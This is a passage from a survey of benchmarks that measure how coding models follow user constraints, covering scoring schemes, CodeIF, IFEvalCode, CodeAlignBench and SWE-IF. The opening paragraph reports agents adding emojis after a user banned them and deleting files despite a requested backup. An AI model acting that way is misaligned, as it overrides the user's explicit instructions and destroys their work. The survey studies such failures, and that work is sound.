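All these scores give equal weight to rules of very different importance. MiniMax (2026), which co-developed OctoBench, lists common complaints about coding agents. In one, an agent puts smiley faces in code comments after the user has banned emojis. In another, an agent deletes files even though the user asked for a backup before any modification. If a task has 33 checks, either mistake lowers its per-constraint rate by about 3 points and reduces its all-or-nothing score to zero.

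Common kinds of rule also dominate the pooled rate. In ANCHOR, rules about workflow, the scope of changes and testing make up 55 percent of the 2,836 individual constraints. Security and dangerous operations account for 49 constraints, or 1.7 percent, so an agent could break every one of them and lose less than 2 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these proportions reflect how they built the benchmark, not what engineers need. The wording of a checklist also affects the score, because splitting "report the changed files, the commands run and the test results" into three checks triples that instruction's weight.

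An obvious remedy is to give important constraints more weight. *StructFlowBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, uses a weighted rate, where wⱼ is the weight of constraint j:

Weighted rate = Σⱼ wⱼ s(j) / Σⱼ wⱼ

Suppose a backup rule has a weight of 7 and three formatting rules have a weight of 1 each. An agent that breaks only the backup rule scores 30 percent, instead of the 75 percent it would get with equal weights. But with enough minor rules, the agent can still get a high score despite the failure. It would score 90 percent if there were 63 formatting rules instead of three.

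*CFBench* avoids this by failing any reply that doesn't meet every primary requirement. A reply that meets them all scores 0.5 plus half the share of secondary requirements it meets, and it passes if its score is above 0.8. This means it must meet more than 60 percent of the secondary requirements, so three out of five isn't enough. The threshold is based on user feedback. The priority satisfaction rate is the share of replies that pass.

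Someone still has to decide which rules are important. Zhu and colleagues recommend fixing any weights before comparing systems, so that no one can choose weights that favor a particular model. They also point out that their own all-or-nothing rate can give a zero to an agent that did what the user wanted. Some ANCHOR instructions contain two rules in tension and state which one takes priority. An agent that correctly sacrifices the less important rule passes the check on priority, but the sacrificed rule still counts as broken, so the task gets a zero.

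### Choosing a score

The per-constraint rate suits a developer who reviews every change, because it gives a rough idea of how much there will be to fix. It is also better for comparing weak models. With the open-source harness OpenCode, DeepSeek-V3.2 kept every rule in 1.7 percent of ANCHOR's 358 tasks and Qwen-3.5-Plus did so in 2.5 percent, a difference of about three tasks. Their per-constraint rates were much further apart, at 38.5 and 51.7 percent.

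The all-or-nothing rate suits an automated system that rejects any change that breaks a rule. Vasileva considers it the relevant measure for deployed models in general, reasoning that all constraints must hold at once. This reasoning holds only if every rule is essential. A user who mainly worries about deleted files needs the success rate for the backup rule alone, which neither overall score provides.

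The choice between scoring individual constraints and scoring whole prompts can reverse a ranking. In Vasileva's tests, Llama 3.1 405B satisfied 46.4 percent of constraints and Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 42.1 percent, but Gemini satisfied every constraint in 39.4 percent of prompts and Llama in only 12.4 percent. Part of this difference may come from pooling constraints across prompts, which gives a prompt with 12 constraints 12 times the weight of a prompt with one. The all-or-nothing rate counts every prompt equally.

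Neither rate measures whether the code works. Claude Opus 4.8, the leading model on ANCHOR, completed 43.6 percent of the tasks and kept every rule in 19.0 percent. It did both in at most 19.0 percent of tasks, and possibly far fewer. Harada and colleagues report a combined rate for their Python problems, counting only programs that pass all the tests and follow all the style rules.

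## Rules about how code is written

A model's score on a benchmark also depends on which rules the benchmark contains. Rules for code can cover variable names, kinds of loop, line length or choice of algorithm. Three benchmarks from 2025 test such rules on short programs. The rules in one come from filled-in templates, those in another from requests that programmers wrote to be difficult, and those in the third from changes that developers wanted made to working code.

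### Thirteen rules for one program

Yan and colleagues built CodeIF from 1,200 programming tasks in older benchmarks such as McEval and FullStackBench. It has 353 tasks in Java, 348 in Python, 269 in C++ and 230 in Go. (CodeIF-Bench, despite the name, is a separate benchmark for instructions that arrive over several turns.)

One CodeIF task is to write a caching module, which keeps data in memory so that a program can fetch it quickly. When the cache is full, the module must discard the entry that has gone unused the longest. The first constraint is that the code must be in C++. CodeIF tasks have an average of 12.9 constraints, drawn from 50 templates in eight categories.

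Each example in the table fills in one template from its category to suit the caching task. The last two columns show how often two models from late 2024 followed the constraints in each category.

| Category | Templates | Example | Share of all constraints (%) | GPT-4o (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 11 | No line exceeds 80 characters | 22.8 | 68.5 | 78.0 |
| Structural control | 10 | No if statements for decisions | 14.2 | 66.6 | 73.2 |
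| Variable | 9 | Define a variable named capacity | 18.2 | 78.4 | 86.6 |
| Interface | 2 | Define an interface named Cache | 6.0 | 78.6 | 87.6 |
| Function | 3 | Include a function named evict | 7.9 | 77.9 | 86.6 |
| Class | 2 | Define a class named LRUCache | 7.5 | 78.5 | 87.3 |
| File | 4 | Do not use the Boost library | 9.8 | 70.6 | 76.2 |
| Combination | 9 | LRUCache implements Cache | 13.5 | 75.5 | 83.1 |

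Human experts wrote constraints for about 20 tasks, and GPT-4 used them as examples when fitting the templates to the other tasks. Language models also listed the dependencies between constraints, and people reviewed the dataset.

The templates include several pairs of opposites. One task might require global variables, which any part of a program can change, while another forbids them, so a model can't satisfy every list through good habits alone. But some of the rules are odd, such as requiring global variables, which most style guides discourage. The prompt also requires efficient code that isn't overly complicated, which a random list of rules can make difficult.

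### Which rules the models broke

Yan and colleagues tested 35 models, mostly from 2024. They divided the tasks into an easy half, with 12.0 constraints on average, and a hard half, with 13.8. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o met every constraint in 44.1 percent of the easy tasks and 32.5 percent of the hard ones. They report Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36.2 percent as the best result on the hard half, but their appendix lists 37.0 percent for DeepSeek-Coder. The smallest Llama model scored 2.2 percent.

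The two extra constraints are only part of what makes the hard tasks hard. GPT-4o's per-constraint rate also fell, from 79.2 to 70.2 percent, so the typical constraint was harder to follow. The lists may contain harder rules, or the rules may interfere with each other more often.

Both models in the table did best when they had to create something with a given name, and worst on structural control, global rules and files. A likely reason is that adding a class named LRUCache takes one line, while a ban on if statements applies to the whole program, and a single if statement anywhere violates it. Yan and colleagues found that models often ignored bans, and still wrote if statements when told to make decisions with a dictionary or some other substitute.

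Constraints in the combination category cover several parts of a program at once. Both models did better on this category than on global rules, although Yan and colleagues describe it as a comprehensive challenge. Naming conventions were a weak point within the easier categories. Models told to use PascalCase, which would turn current_power into CurrentPower, often kept the lowercase letters or the underscore.

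The paper's results suggest that Python was the hardest of the four languages, although the paper gives that description to C++. DeepSeek-V3 followed every constraint in 31.5 percent of Python tasks, compared with 40.4 percent in Go, 43.5 percent in C++ and 49.7 percent in Java. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also followed every constraint least often in Python.

This may have more to do with the templates than with the models. Several templates call for interfaces, switch statements or constants, which are standard parts of Java but have only rough equivalents in Python. Yan and colleagues use a switch statement in Python as an example of a request that a model can't satisfy directly.

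### When nobody runs the code

CodeIF relies entirely on a judge model, GPT-4, which reads the task, the constraints and the code and answers yes or no for each constraint. Its answers agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 150 replies. But the paper describes no step for compiling, running or testing the code.

CodeIF measures only compliance, so a caching module could get a perfect score even if it discards the wrong entry or doesn't compile.

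The lack of testing also makes it easier to satisfy a rule only superficially. A program could import a required library without using it, or include a while loop that does nothing. A careful judge might still object to such code, but its prompt only tells it to check that the code uses any required method, not that the method serves a purpose.

Adding tests to CodeIF would take some work because each task would need tests that match its own list of rules. The older benchmarks have tests for their tasks, but these call functions by particular names, so a correct program would fail if a CodeIF constraint gave the function a different name.

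A judge is also an odd choice for many of the 50 templates, since a deterministic check could measure line length, count functions or find every loop.

### Two tests for each program

*IFEvalCode* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems by using two programs for every task. One runs the code to check that it gives the right results, and the other checks that it follows the instructions. The benchmark has 810 problems, each in English and Chinese, with about 100 each for Python, Java, C++, C#, TypeScript, JavaScript, PHP and Shell.

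Six computer science graduates prepared the problems, using code and documentation from websites. The constraints include rules about naming, banned constructs, line count and algorithm speed. The guidelines called for constraints that would be hard for current models, and the graduates discarded any problem that half of a group of leading models could solve.

Most models passed the correctness check more often than the instruction check:

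| Model | Correct, English (%) | Compliant, English (%) | Correct, Chinese (%) | Compliant, Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.5 | 22.6 | 37.9 | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.4 | 21.7 | 34.6 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.6 | 20.5 | 32.2 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.2 | 12.7 | 4.6 | 14.2 |

Yang and colleagues' scores don't establish their conclusion that models are much worse at following instructions about code than at writing correct code, because the instruction check works like an all-or-nothing rate. Each problem has between 2 and 15 constraints, averaging five according to the paper's statistics and three according to its text. A model that kept each of five constraints 75 percent of the time, independently, would score only 24 percent, close to what the leading models got.

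The scores are also low because the graduates left out questions that most models can answer. This makes the benchmark useful for comparing models, but it exaggerates how often they fail at ordinary requests.

Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, reversed the usual pattern. In English it followed the instructions about twice as often as it solved the problem, and in Chinese three times as often. This is possible because the instruction check doesn't test whether the code works.

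Some scores look more like faults in the testing than failures by the models. GPT-4.1 solved 58 percent of the JavaScript problems in English but only 1 percent of the C# ones. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a far weaker model, solved 9.7 percent of the C# problems. Perhaps the tests couldn't run GPT-4.1's C# code because of how it was arranged. No model passed more than 6.8 percent of the instruction checks in C#, while GPT-4.1 passed 52 percent of those in Shell.

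Some Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before they answer. On the Chinese problems, this raised the largest model's correctness from 27.3 to 31.7 percent but lowered its compliance from 20.9 to 2.6 percent. In English, compliance fell only from 19.3 to 14.8 percent. This difference is also suspicious, because the questions are the same in both languages. The checking programs may have mishandled something in the format of the Chinese replies. A model might lose track of its instructions while working on a hard problem, but that wouldn't explain such a large difference.

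The published tables also contain errors. DeepSeek-R1 has exactly the same score in English and Chinese for every programming language, so one set of scores was probably copied from the other. Small differences between models are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Yang and colleagues also compared which problems a model passed in English and in Chinese. The model solved largely the same problems in both languages, but the problems where it followed the instructions overlapped much less. Compliance therefore seems less stable than correctness. Some of that instability may be chance, because a model's answers can vary between attempts. Running the English prompts twice would show how much.

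### Training on constraints

The same paper shows that training helps. Yang and colleagues generated training examples in two ways. In the "forward" method, a model received a type of constraint and wrote a problem around it. In the "backward" method, the model wrote a problem and a solution, then listed constraints that the solution already satisfied. They kept only the examples that passed both kinds of check.

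They used these examples to train Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Its correctness on the English problems rose from 29.9 to 40.3 percent, and its reported compliance rose from 20.7 to 34.2 percent. The compliance gain is probably smaller, because the trained model's compliance scores for the eight programming languages average only 28.6 percent.

The backward method is an easy way to get rules that are possible to follow, since code that follows them already exists. The rules describe code that a model wrote without being given them, so they may be closer to the model's habits than the rules a programmer would think to state.

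### Changes that developers asked for

*CodeAlignBench* (Mehralian, Shar et al., 2025) takes its rules from developers instead. The researchers, who work at Apple, recruited 30 developers with 3 to 16 years of experience, ten each for Python, Java and JavaScript. They showed each developer pairs of solutions that language models had written for programming competition problems. Both solutions in a pair passed all the tests, so the developers had to choose between them on other grounds.

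After choosing, the developer wrote an instruction to make the less attractive solution more like the other one. Developers could also say they had no preference. Five of the pairs appeared twice, and the researchers excluded anyone whose choices were inconsistent.

The researchers sorted the answers with the help of language models and removed instructions that were ambiguous, contradictory or too specific to one program. For example, "use more descriptive names" can apply to many programs, but a request to rename one particular function can't. This left 228 instructions of three types:

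- **Cosmetic** instructions concern presentation, such as adding comments or using consistent names. There are 32 of these.
- **Structural** instructions change how the code is built but keep its basic logic. An example is to use a dictionary for mapping. There are just over 100.
- **Semantic** instructions change the algorithm, improve performance or fix possible errors. There are 89, of which 54 concern performance.

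The benchmark then collects solutions from the models under test and picks which of these instructions apply to each solution. For example, "Avoid using recursion" applies only if the solution is recursive. A model therefore gets no credit for a rule that its first solution already satisfied.

In the follow-up setting, the model receives the problem, an existing solution and the instruction. In the predefined setting, it receives only the problem and the instruction, and writes the program from scratch.

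One follow-up task starts with a short Python function that finds which words in a list contain a given letter. The instruction is to add test cases that validate the main logic. Claude Sonnet 4 returned the function unchanged, while GPT-5 mini added five examples with the expected results. Both versions of the function work, but only GPT-5 mini followed the instruction.

The table shows the share of instructions that five models followed.

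| Model | Python, predefined / follow-up (%) | Java, predefined / follow-up (%) | JavaScript, predefined / follow-up (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74 / 90 | 65 / 93 | 71 / 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 / 88 | 66 / 79 | 64 / 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 / 83 | 72 / 83 | 53 / 82 |
| GPT-4o | 51 / 83 | 54 / 74 | 52 / 79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47 / 64 | 54 / 58 | 41 / 62 |

The predefined scores have margins of error of about 6 points for Python, 8 for JavaScript and 10 for Java, so the order of the top three models isn't reliable. The advantage of the follow-up setting is much clearer, with a median gain across the ten models of 18 points in Python, 24 in JavaScript and 15 in Java.

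Mehralian and colleagues suggest two explanations. The earlier code may help a model understand what the developer wants, or one instruction may be easier to follow when the model doesn't also have to solve the problem.

The wording of the instructions may also matter. Some of them, such as "use a more efficient algorithm" or "remove unnecessary comments", only make full sense as a response to existing code. In the follow-up setting, the checker can compare the code before and after the change, but in the predefined setting it has only the new program and no baseline for judging "more efficient".

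The models did best on structural instructions. In Python, GPT-5 followed 90 percent of these in the predefined setting, 77 percent of the semantic ones and only 55 percent of the cosmetic ones. Rule-based checks grade some instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4 judges the rest. The low cosmetic score is surprising, since writing good comments seems easier than changing an algorithm. One possible reason is that many cosmetic instructions are matters of taste, so the checker may reject a name that another reader would consider concise.

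### Invented and natural rules

The three benchmarks differ in almost every part of their design:

| Benchmark | Where the constraints come from | Constraints per task | What checks them | Is correctness scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIF | Templates that GPT-4 adapted to each task | 12.9 on average | GPT-4 | No |
| IFEvalCode | Programmers who aimed to challenge models | 2 to 15 | A program for each problem | Yes, separately |
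| CodeAlignBench | Changes that developers requested | 1 | Rules or a judge model, depending on the instruction | No |

Mehralian and colleagues argue that many earlier benchmarks use artificial tasks and favor rules that are easy to check. This is a fair criticism of CodeIF. Few people would give a model 13 rules for one short program or ask for a switch statement in Python. A low score could mean that a model is bad at following strange requests it will rarely get.

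Invented rules still have some advantages. They are usually precise, and a researcher can write as many as a test needs. They can also help show whether a model is following the prompt or just doing what it usually does. A model that uses global variables when the prompt requires them is probably responding to the prompt, whereas it might have used descriptive names without being told to.

The developers' instructions are more natural, but they may not represent what people ask for at work. They come from 30 people who were prompted to write an instruction while looking at solutions to competition problems. A developer on a real project might care more about which library the team uses or how the code reports errors. None of the three benchmarks tests rules that span a whole repository.

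Natural instructions also conflict. The catalog includes requests both to add comments and to remove them, and both to split code into functions and to merge small functions into the main code. Each can be reasonable, because developers have different tastes and programs have different faults. A model can't satisfy them all by learning one good style, so it has to attend to each request.

Whether a model follows an instruction may depend more on how much the instruction demands than on whether it sounds natural. CodeIF gives models long lists of artificial constraints, and GPT-4o kept 74.8 percent of the individual constraints. CodeAlignBench's predefined setting gives one ordinary request at a time, yet GPT-4o followed only 51 percent of its Python instructions. CodeIF's lists include many easy constraints, such as writing the program in the right language, while CodeAlignBench chooses instructions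 that require changes to existing code. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks and judges, and may have used different versions of GPT-4o.

These results all come from models that are now old. The published CodeIF scores cover models up to around the end of 2024, the IFEvalCode scores up to the first half of 2025, and the CodeAlignBench scores up to GPT-5. On SWE-IF, which also tests rules about code, Claude 4 Opus followed 86 to 89 percent of individual constraints when writing a program in one turn, according to Zhong and colleagues. Huang and colleagues report that two models from 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, followed 85.9 and 83.1 percent of the rules in Harness-IF, respectively. Harness-IF tests coding agents on a wider range of rules, so its scores don't measure how much either model would improve on the older results.

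## Whether following style rules makes code less correct

A limit on line length or a required comment format shouldn't change what a program computes, so in principle a model can follow such rules and still solve as many problems. SWE-IF tests this by adding style and structure rules to programming problems that already have unit tests, then measuring how many problems a model solves with and without the rules. It scores correctness and compliance separately, as does IFEvalCode, for which Yang and colleagues wrote two checks per problem.

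Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, first released the study as *Vibe Checker*. The name comes from "vibe coding", in which a user has a model write and revise a program until it feels right. The study appeared under its current name at the machine learning conference ICML 2026.

### From 800 linter rules to 30 constraints

The constraints come mainly from Ruff, a widely used Python linter with more than 800 rules. A linter scans code for style problems and likely mistakes without running it. Zhong and colleagues merged overlapping rules and dropped those that matter only in unusual programs. They also added constraints on text outside the code, which a linter can't check.

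The researchers then removed the easy constraints. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash attempt a set of hard programming problems under each remaining constraint, and dropped any that the model followed more than 90 percent of the time without solving fewer problems. After a final review they had 30 constraints, which they call VeriCode. Each has a deterministic check, and 27 of the checks run Ruff.

This filter makes compliance scores lower than they would be for an ordinary style guide, since a good model easily follows most of the rules in one. It may also exaggerate the harm to correctness, because a constraint that the model followed easily could stay in the set if it made the model solve fewer problems. For their Python style test, Harada and colleagues instead dropped rules that models almost never followed, so the absolute scores from the two tests are hard to compare.

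SWE-IF adds five constraints to each of 1,140 practical problems from BigCodeBench that use software libraries and 1,055 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The resulting benchmarks are Big-SWE-IF and Live-SWE-IF. For each problem, Claude 4 Opus went through the 30 constraints in random order and picked ones that were relevant and didn't conflict with those already chosen. A language model also filled in values such as the maximum line length. Two of the researchers checked 500 of the chosen constraints and found no irrelevant or conflicting ones.

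The models attempted each problem in two settings. In the single-turn setting, the prompt contained the problem and all the constraints. In the multi-turn setting, the model first solved the problem without constraints, then received one constraint per message and revised its program each time, with only the last version counting.

### How much correctness the models lost

The study's measure of lost correctness is functional regression. If S₀ is the share of problems a model solves without constraints and Sₖ is the share it solves with k constraints, then:

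FRₖ = (S₀ − Sₖ) / S₀

OpenAI's o4-mini solved 80.95 percent of the 1,055 plain contest problems. With five constraints in one prompt, it solved about 71.0 percent, or about 105 fewer problems. Its functional regression was therefore (80.95 − 71.0)/80.95, or 12.3 percent.

Because the formula divides by the starting score, a small drop looks large for a weak model. Claude 3 Haiku's regression in the same setting was 30.1 percent, more than twice o4-mini's, but its score fell only from 22.1 to 15.4 percent, and it lost fewer problems than o4-mini did.

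With five constraints in a single prompt, the average regression was 5.85 percent for 31 models on Big-SWE-IF and 6.61 percent for 24 models on Live-SWE-IF. This means the average model solved about 3 fewer problems per hundred on Big-SWE-IF and about 4 fewer on Live-SWE-IF. The researchers left seven models out of the Live-SWE-IF average because those models too often failed to return complete replies to the contest problems.

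These losses are real but fairly small, and some models had none. *Vibe Checker* states that correctness fell for all models, but its tables include exceptions. In the single-turn setting on Big-SWE-IF, Claude 4 Opus rose from 51.1 percent without constraints to 52.1 percent with five, a gain of 12 problems. It also did slightly better with one to four constraints than with none. On Live-SWE-IF, GPT-4o mini improved from 22.3 to 25.1 percent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite also gained.

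Some of these gains may be chance. When Zhong and colleagues ran four Gemini models five times each, the scores typically varied by only a few tenths of a point, but they didn't repeat the runs for Claude, which they used at a setting that makes its output more random. Extra requirements can also help. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested prompts on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, and found that asking GPT-4o mini for XML formatting raised its average score from 78.1 to 82.0 percent, while stressing urgency raised it from 76.6 to 80.2 percent. When a prompt combined several such demands, the effects didn't simply add up.

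### How a style rule can break a program

Many of the rules in SWE-IF affect more than appearance. One limits each function to two branches (such as if statements or loops) by default. Contest solutions often need more, so the model has to split its algorithm into several functions and pass the right values between them, which creates new chances for error. Rules about logic make up 42.3 percent of the constraints on Live-SWE-IF and 35.9 percent on Big-SWE-IF. That difference might be one reason for the larger losses on contest problems, although the study doesn't report the loss for each kind of rule.

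Sometimes code that follows a rule fails because of a flaw in the test. One constraint requires the model to handle files with pathlib, a newer Python library, instead of older functions such as open(). Some unit tests replace open() with a fake version so that they don't need a real file. A program that follows the constraint bypasses the fake version, looks for a file that doesn't exist and fails. According to the notes on this constraint, it shouldn't be used for code that calls open() because of this problem. Library rules are only 0.1 percent of the constraints on Live-SWE-IF, so the problem can't explain the losses there.

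Requirements about a program's architecture seem to do much more damage. In *Constraint Decay* (2026), Dente, Satriani and Papotti had coding agents build the server side of web applications, sometimes requiring a particular database or code structure. According to *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), adding architectural constraints lowered performance by an average of 30 percentage points over 80 tasks, seven models and two harnesses. An agent that has to use a particular database must write and connect more parts than one that can store its data in any way, so this result is weak evidence of how much requiring shorter lines or tidier comments would lower performance.

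### How often models kept all five

In the single-turn setting with five constraints, Claude 4 Opus had the best all-or-nothing rate on Big-SWE-IF, at 46.75 percent, and GPT-5 had the best on Live-SWE-IF, at 40.95 percent. With one constraint, their rates were 88.8 and 82.2 percent.

Most of that fall comes from counting a task as a success only when the model follows every constraint. Claude 4 Opus still followed 85.6 percent of individual constraints when given five. If its failures were independent, it would follow all five in 0.856⁵, or 46.0 percent, of tasks, which is almost exactly its actual rate. The same calculation gives 39.0 percent for GPT-5 on the contest problems, so it fits the results much better here than on the agent benchmarks.

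Compliance varied widely by type of rule. The table shows results for three models on Big-SWE-IF with five constraints in one prompt.

| Category | Constraints in VeriCode | Example | Claude 4 Opus (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 9 | No line exceeds 79 characters | 83.3 | 90.3 | 73.6 |
| Logic | 9 | At most two branches per function | 88.7 | 84.4 | 93.6 |
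| Documentation | 6 | Describe each function in Google's comment format | 79.4 | 52.3 | 68.6 |
| Error handling | 4 | Use the name OSError, not its older aliases | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| Libraries | 2 | Use pathlib for files | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Zhong and colleagues suggest that models do well on error handling and libraries because those rules involve small, recognizable pieces of code. The checks are also easy to pass because Ruff looks for violations. A program that never mentions the older names for OSError passes that rule, even if it doesn't handle file errors.

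On Big-SWE-IF, Claude 4 Opus solved 52.1 percent of the problems and followed every constraint in 46.75 percent. These scores don't show how often it did both, which could be anywhere from almost zero to 46.75 percent of the problems.

### All at once or one at a time

On average, models followed more constraints in the multi-turn setting than in the single-turn setting, but lost more correctness. With five constraints, the average regression rose from 5.9 to 9.5 percent on Big-SWE-IF and from 6.6 to 9.9 percent on Live-SWE-IF. The all-or-nothing rate was also higher, by 3 to 4.5 points on Big-SWE-IF and about 8 points on Live-SWE-IF. GPT-5 had the best multi-turn rate on both benchmarks, at 48.5 and 50.1 percent.

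Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model given everything in one prompt tends to prioritize a working program, while separate messages let it concentrate on each rule. Each revision can also break code that worked, even though the system prompt includes an instruction to preserve functionality.

Results for the seven models the study features vary a lot around these averages. Each cell gives the single-turn figure and then the multi-turn figure, both with five constraints. A negative regression is a gain.

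| Model | Big-SWE-IF: regression (%) | Big-SWE-IF: all five kept (%) | Live-SWE-IF: regression (%) | Live-SWE-IF: all five kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | −2.1 / 3.8 | 46.8 / 42.1 | 9.0 / 2.3 | 35.2 / 43.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5 / 5.4 | 35.3 / 42.9 | 9.0 / 2.1 | 28.5 / 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4 / 5.0 | 30.7 / 33.7 | 2.5 / 2.2 | 29.6 / 32.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.4 / 3.7 | 25.7 / 21.8 | 6.7 / 3.7 | 17.1 / 17.8 |
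| GPT-5 | 1.9 / 5.5 | 34.4 / 48.5 | 6.8 / 9.0 | 41.0 / 50.1 |
| o4-mini | 9.6 / 8.1 | 41.3 / 41.8 | 12.3 / 15.9 | 27.2 / 32.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 2.0 / 6.1 | 30.2 / 44.0 | 16.4 / 12.8 | 11.9 / 27.9 |

On the contest problems, five of these seven models did better on both measures when they received the constraints one at a time. On Big-SWE-IF, Claude 4 Opus did better on both when it received all the constraints at once.

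The wording also differs between the settings. The single-turn prompt requires code with no line over the limit, while the multi-turn message instructs the model to review its code and break any line that is too long. The multi-turn wording describes the work more directly, which could account for some of the extra compliance. Benchmarks built for conversations also test instructions that change or cancel earlier ones, which SWE-IF leaves out.

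### The position of a constraint

A constraint's position in the list slightly affected how often models followed it. The table shows the average share of constraints followed at each position on Big-SWE-IF, across all 31 models.

| Setting | First (%) | Second (%) | Third (%) | Fourth (%) | Fifth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 76.0 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 73.8 |
| Multi-turn | 74.7 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 78.9 |

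In the single-turn setting, models kept the first constraint most often and the middle ones least. Zhong and colleagues compare this to the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models overlook information halfway through a long document, although these prompts are only a few hundred tokens (word pieces) long. In the multi-turn setting, models kept the last constraint most often, probably because no later revision could undo it. On Live-SWE-IF, models are not clearly worse at following the middle constraints, but they still follow the first constraint best in a single prompt and the last best over several turns.

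The order was random, so these differences probably don't come from easier rules being in better positions. But difficulty can matter when the order isn't random. *Order Matters* (2025), a study of general instructions with several constraints, found that models did better when the hardest constraints came first. A developer with one especially important style rule might therefore put it at the top of the prompt, but would probably gain only a few points.

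### Do people prefer models that follow the rules?

The study's most ambitious claim is that compliance helps explain which models people like for coding. The evidence comes from LMArena, a website where users compare replies from two models and vote for the better one. LMArena uses more than 800,000 votes in its coding section to calculate an Elo rating for each model. A model's rating rises when it wins, and rises more when it beats a highly rated opponent.

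Zhong and colleagues compared the ratings from September 2025 with a mixture of two scores:

Composite = α × IF + (1 − α) × Func

Func is the share of plain problems a model solves. IF is how often the model follows one constraint in a single prompt. The weight α runs from 0, which counts only correctness, to 1, which counts only compliance.

On Big-SWE-IF, the best weight was 0.4 by Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and 0.7 by Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings. The best weights on Live-SWE-IF were very similar. Compliance alone predicted the ratings better than correctness alone on Big-SWE-IF, by more than 0.1 in Spearman correlation, but correctness alone did better on Live-SWE-IF.

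The study shows its correlations only as curves on a graph, but they can be calculated from its tables, which list scores and ratings for 30 models on Big-SWE-IF. The Pearson correlation with the ratings is about 0.66 for correctness, 0.70 for compliance and 0.75 for the best mixture of the two. With so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.75 correlation is about 0.5 to 0.9, so the mixture's advantage is well within the uncertainty. The researchers also picked the weight that worked best on these same models. Since that weight could have been 0 or 1, the mixture was bound to do at least as well as either score alone. A fairer test would fix the weight first and then try it on new models.

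The correlation can't show that compliance causes people to prefer a model. Developers improve many things at once, so a newer model may solve more problems, follow more rules, explain its code better and understand vague requests. Correctness and compliance, for example, had a correlation of about 0.63 across models. LMArena's voters never saw the programs from SWE-IF and could be responding to any of these qualities. DeepSeek R1 scored below o4-mini on both correctness (49.2 versus 52.3 percent) and compliance (74.0 versus 84.8 percent) but had a higher rating (1458 versus 1428), so voters evidently cared about something else as well.

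Zhong and colleagues also conclude that users care more about instructions in everyday programming and more about correctness in contest problems. Their data can't support this, because they compared both benchmarks' scores with the same LMArena ratings. A simpler explanation is that the contest problems separate strong models from weak ones better. Correctness ranged from 22 to 85 percent on LiveCodeBench, the contest benchmark, but only from 38 to 53 percent on BigCodeBench, and a score that varies little between models can't predict much about their ratings.

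Researchers could settle the causal question more directly by showing programmers a request with a stated rule and two working programs that differ only in whether they follow it, then counting which one they choose. CodeAlignBench comes close to this design, but the developers in its study wrote their instructions after choosing. Their choices show that working programs can differ in appeal, but they don't measure how much breaking a stated rule reduces that appeal.

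## Instructions that arrive over several turns

Programmers often think of a requirement only after seeing the first version of the code. SWE-IF's multi-turn setting imitates this by sending one rule per message, but it scores only the final program. That score doesn't show which edit broke a rule or whether the model could have fixed the problem if the user had pointed it out.

A test with several turns can measure three separate abilities: writing code that follows the newest instruction, continuing to follow earlier instructions as the code changes, and repairing a failure after the user points it out.

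Suppose a user asks for a Python function that averages a list of prices, and the model writes one that works. The user then asks for the function to raise a ValueError, Python's standard error for unsuitable input, when the list is empty, and the model adds a check. Next, the user wants the function to ignore missing prices. The model rewrites it to filter them out correctly but omits the check, so an empty list makes the program divide by zero. When the user reports the crash, the model makes the function return 0 for an empty list, which stops the crash but still doesn't raise the ValueError the user asked for.

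| Turn | What the user wants | Correct average | ValueError for an empty list | Missing prices ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A function that averages prices | Pass | – | – |
| 2 | A ValueError for an empty list | Pass | Pass | – |
| 3 | No missing prices in the average | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 4 | A fix for the crash | Pass | Fail | Pass |

At turn 3 the model followed the new instruction but violated an earlier one, and at turn 4 it failed to fix the violation. Scoring only the newest instruction would give the third version full marks.

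### Instructions taken from code review

*CodeIF-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases its follow-up instructions on code review, in which programmers comment on a colleague's changes before accepting them. The researchers selected 500 varied comments from real reviews and had GPT-4o generalize each into a type of request. Two software engineers then reduced these to nine types.

Seven of them apply to any function: checking inputs and outputs, handling errors, handling edge cases, extending what the function does, adding annotations, limiting complexity and following a coding standard. The other two apply only to code in a repository. They test whether a new function uses the relevant existing code, and whether it uses that code correctly.

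The benchmark has 122 Python tasks, with 50 from MBPP, a set of basic problems, and 72 from DevEval, which draws on real projects. For each task, GPT-4o wrote instructions of the kinds that suited it and a unit test for each instruction. Two developers ran the tests and corrected mistakes. The final set has 879 instructions, and a program can check each one separately.

In one failure, a small Qwen model wrote a function that raised a ValueError under the right condition but with the wrong error message. The instruction's own test catches this mistake, which the initial task's tests would miss.

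Wang and colleagues compared four settings. The model received the task alone, the task plus one instruction in the same message, the task followed by the same instruction in a second message, or a series of instructions over at least five turns. The instructions in the series didn't contradict each other. In every setting, the code counted as a success only if it passed the tests for the initial task and for all the instructions so far.

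The table shows the results for nine models. "Simple" tasks need only Python's standard features, while "same-file" tasks also need other code from the file.

| Model | Simple: task alone (%) | Simple: instruction in same message (%) | Simple: instruction in second message (%) | Simple: several turns (%) | Same-file: task alone (%) | Same-file: instruction in same message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
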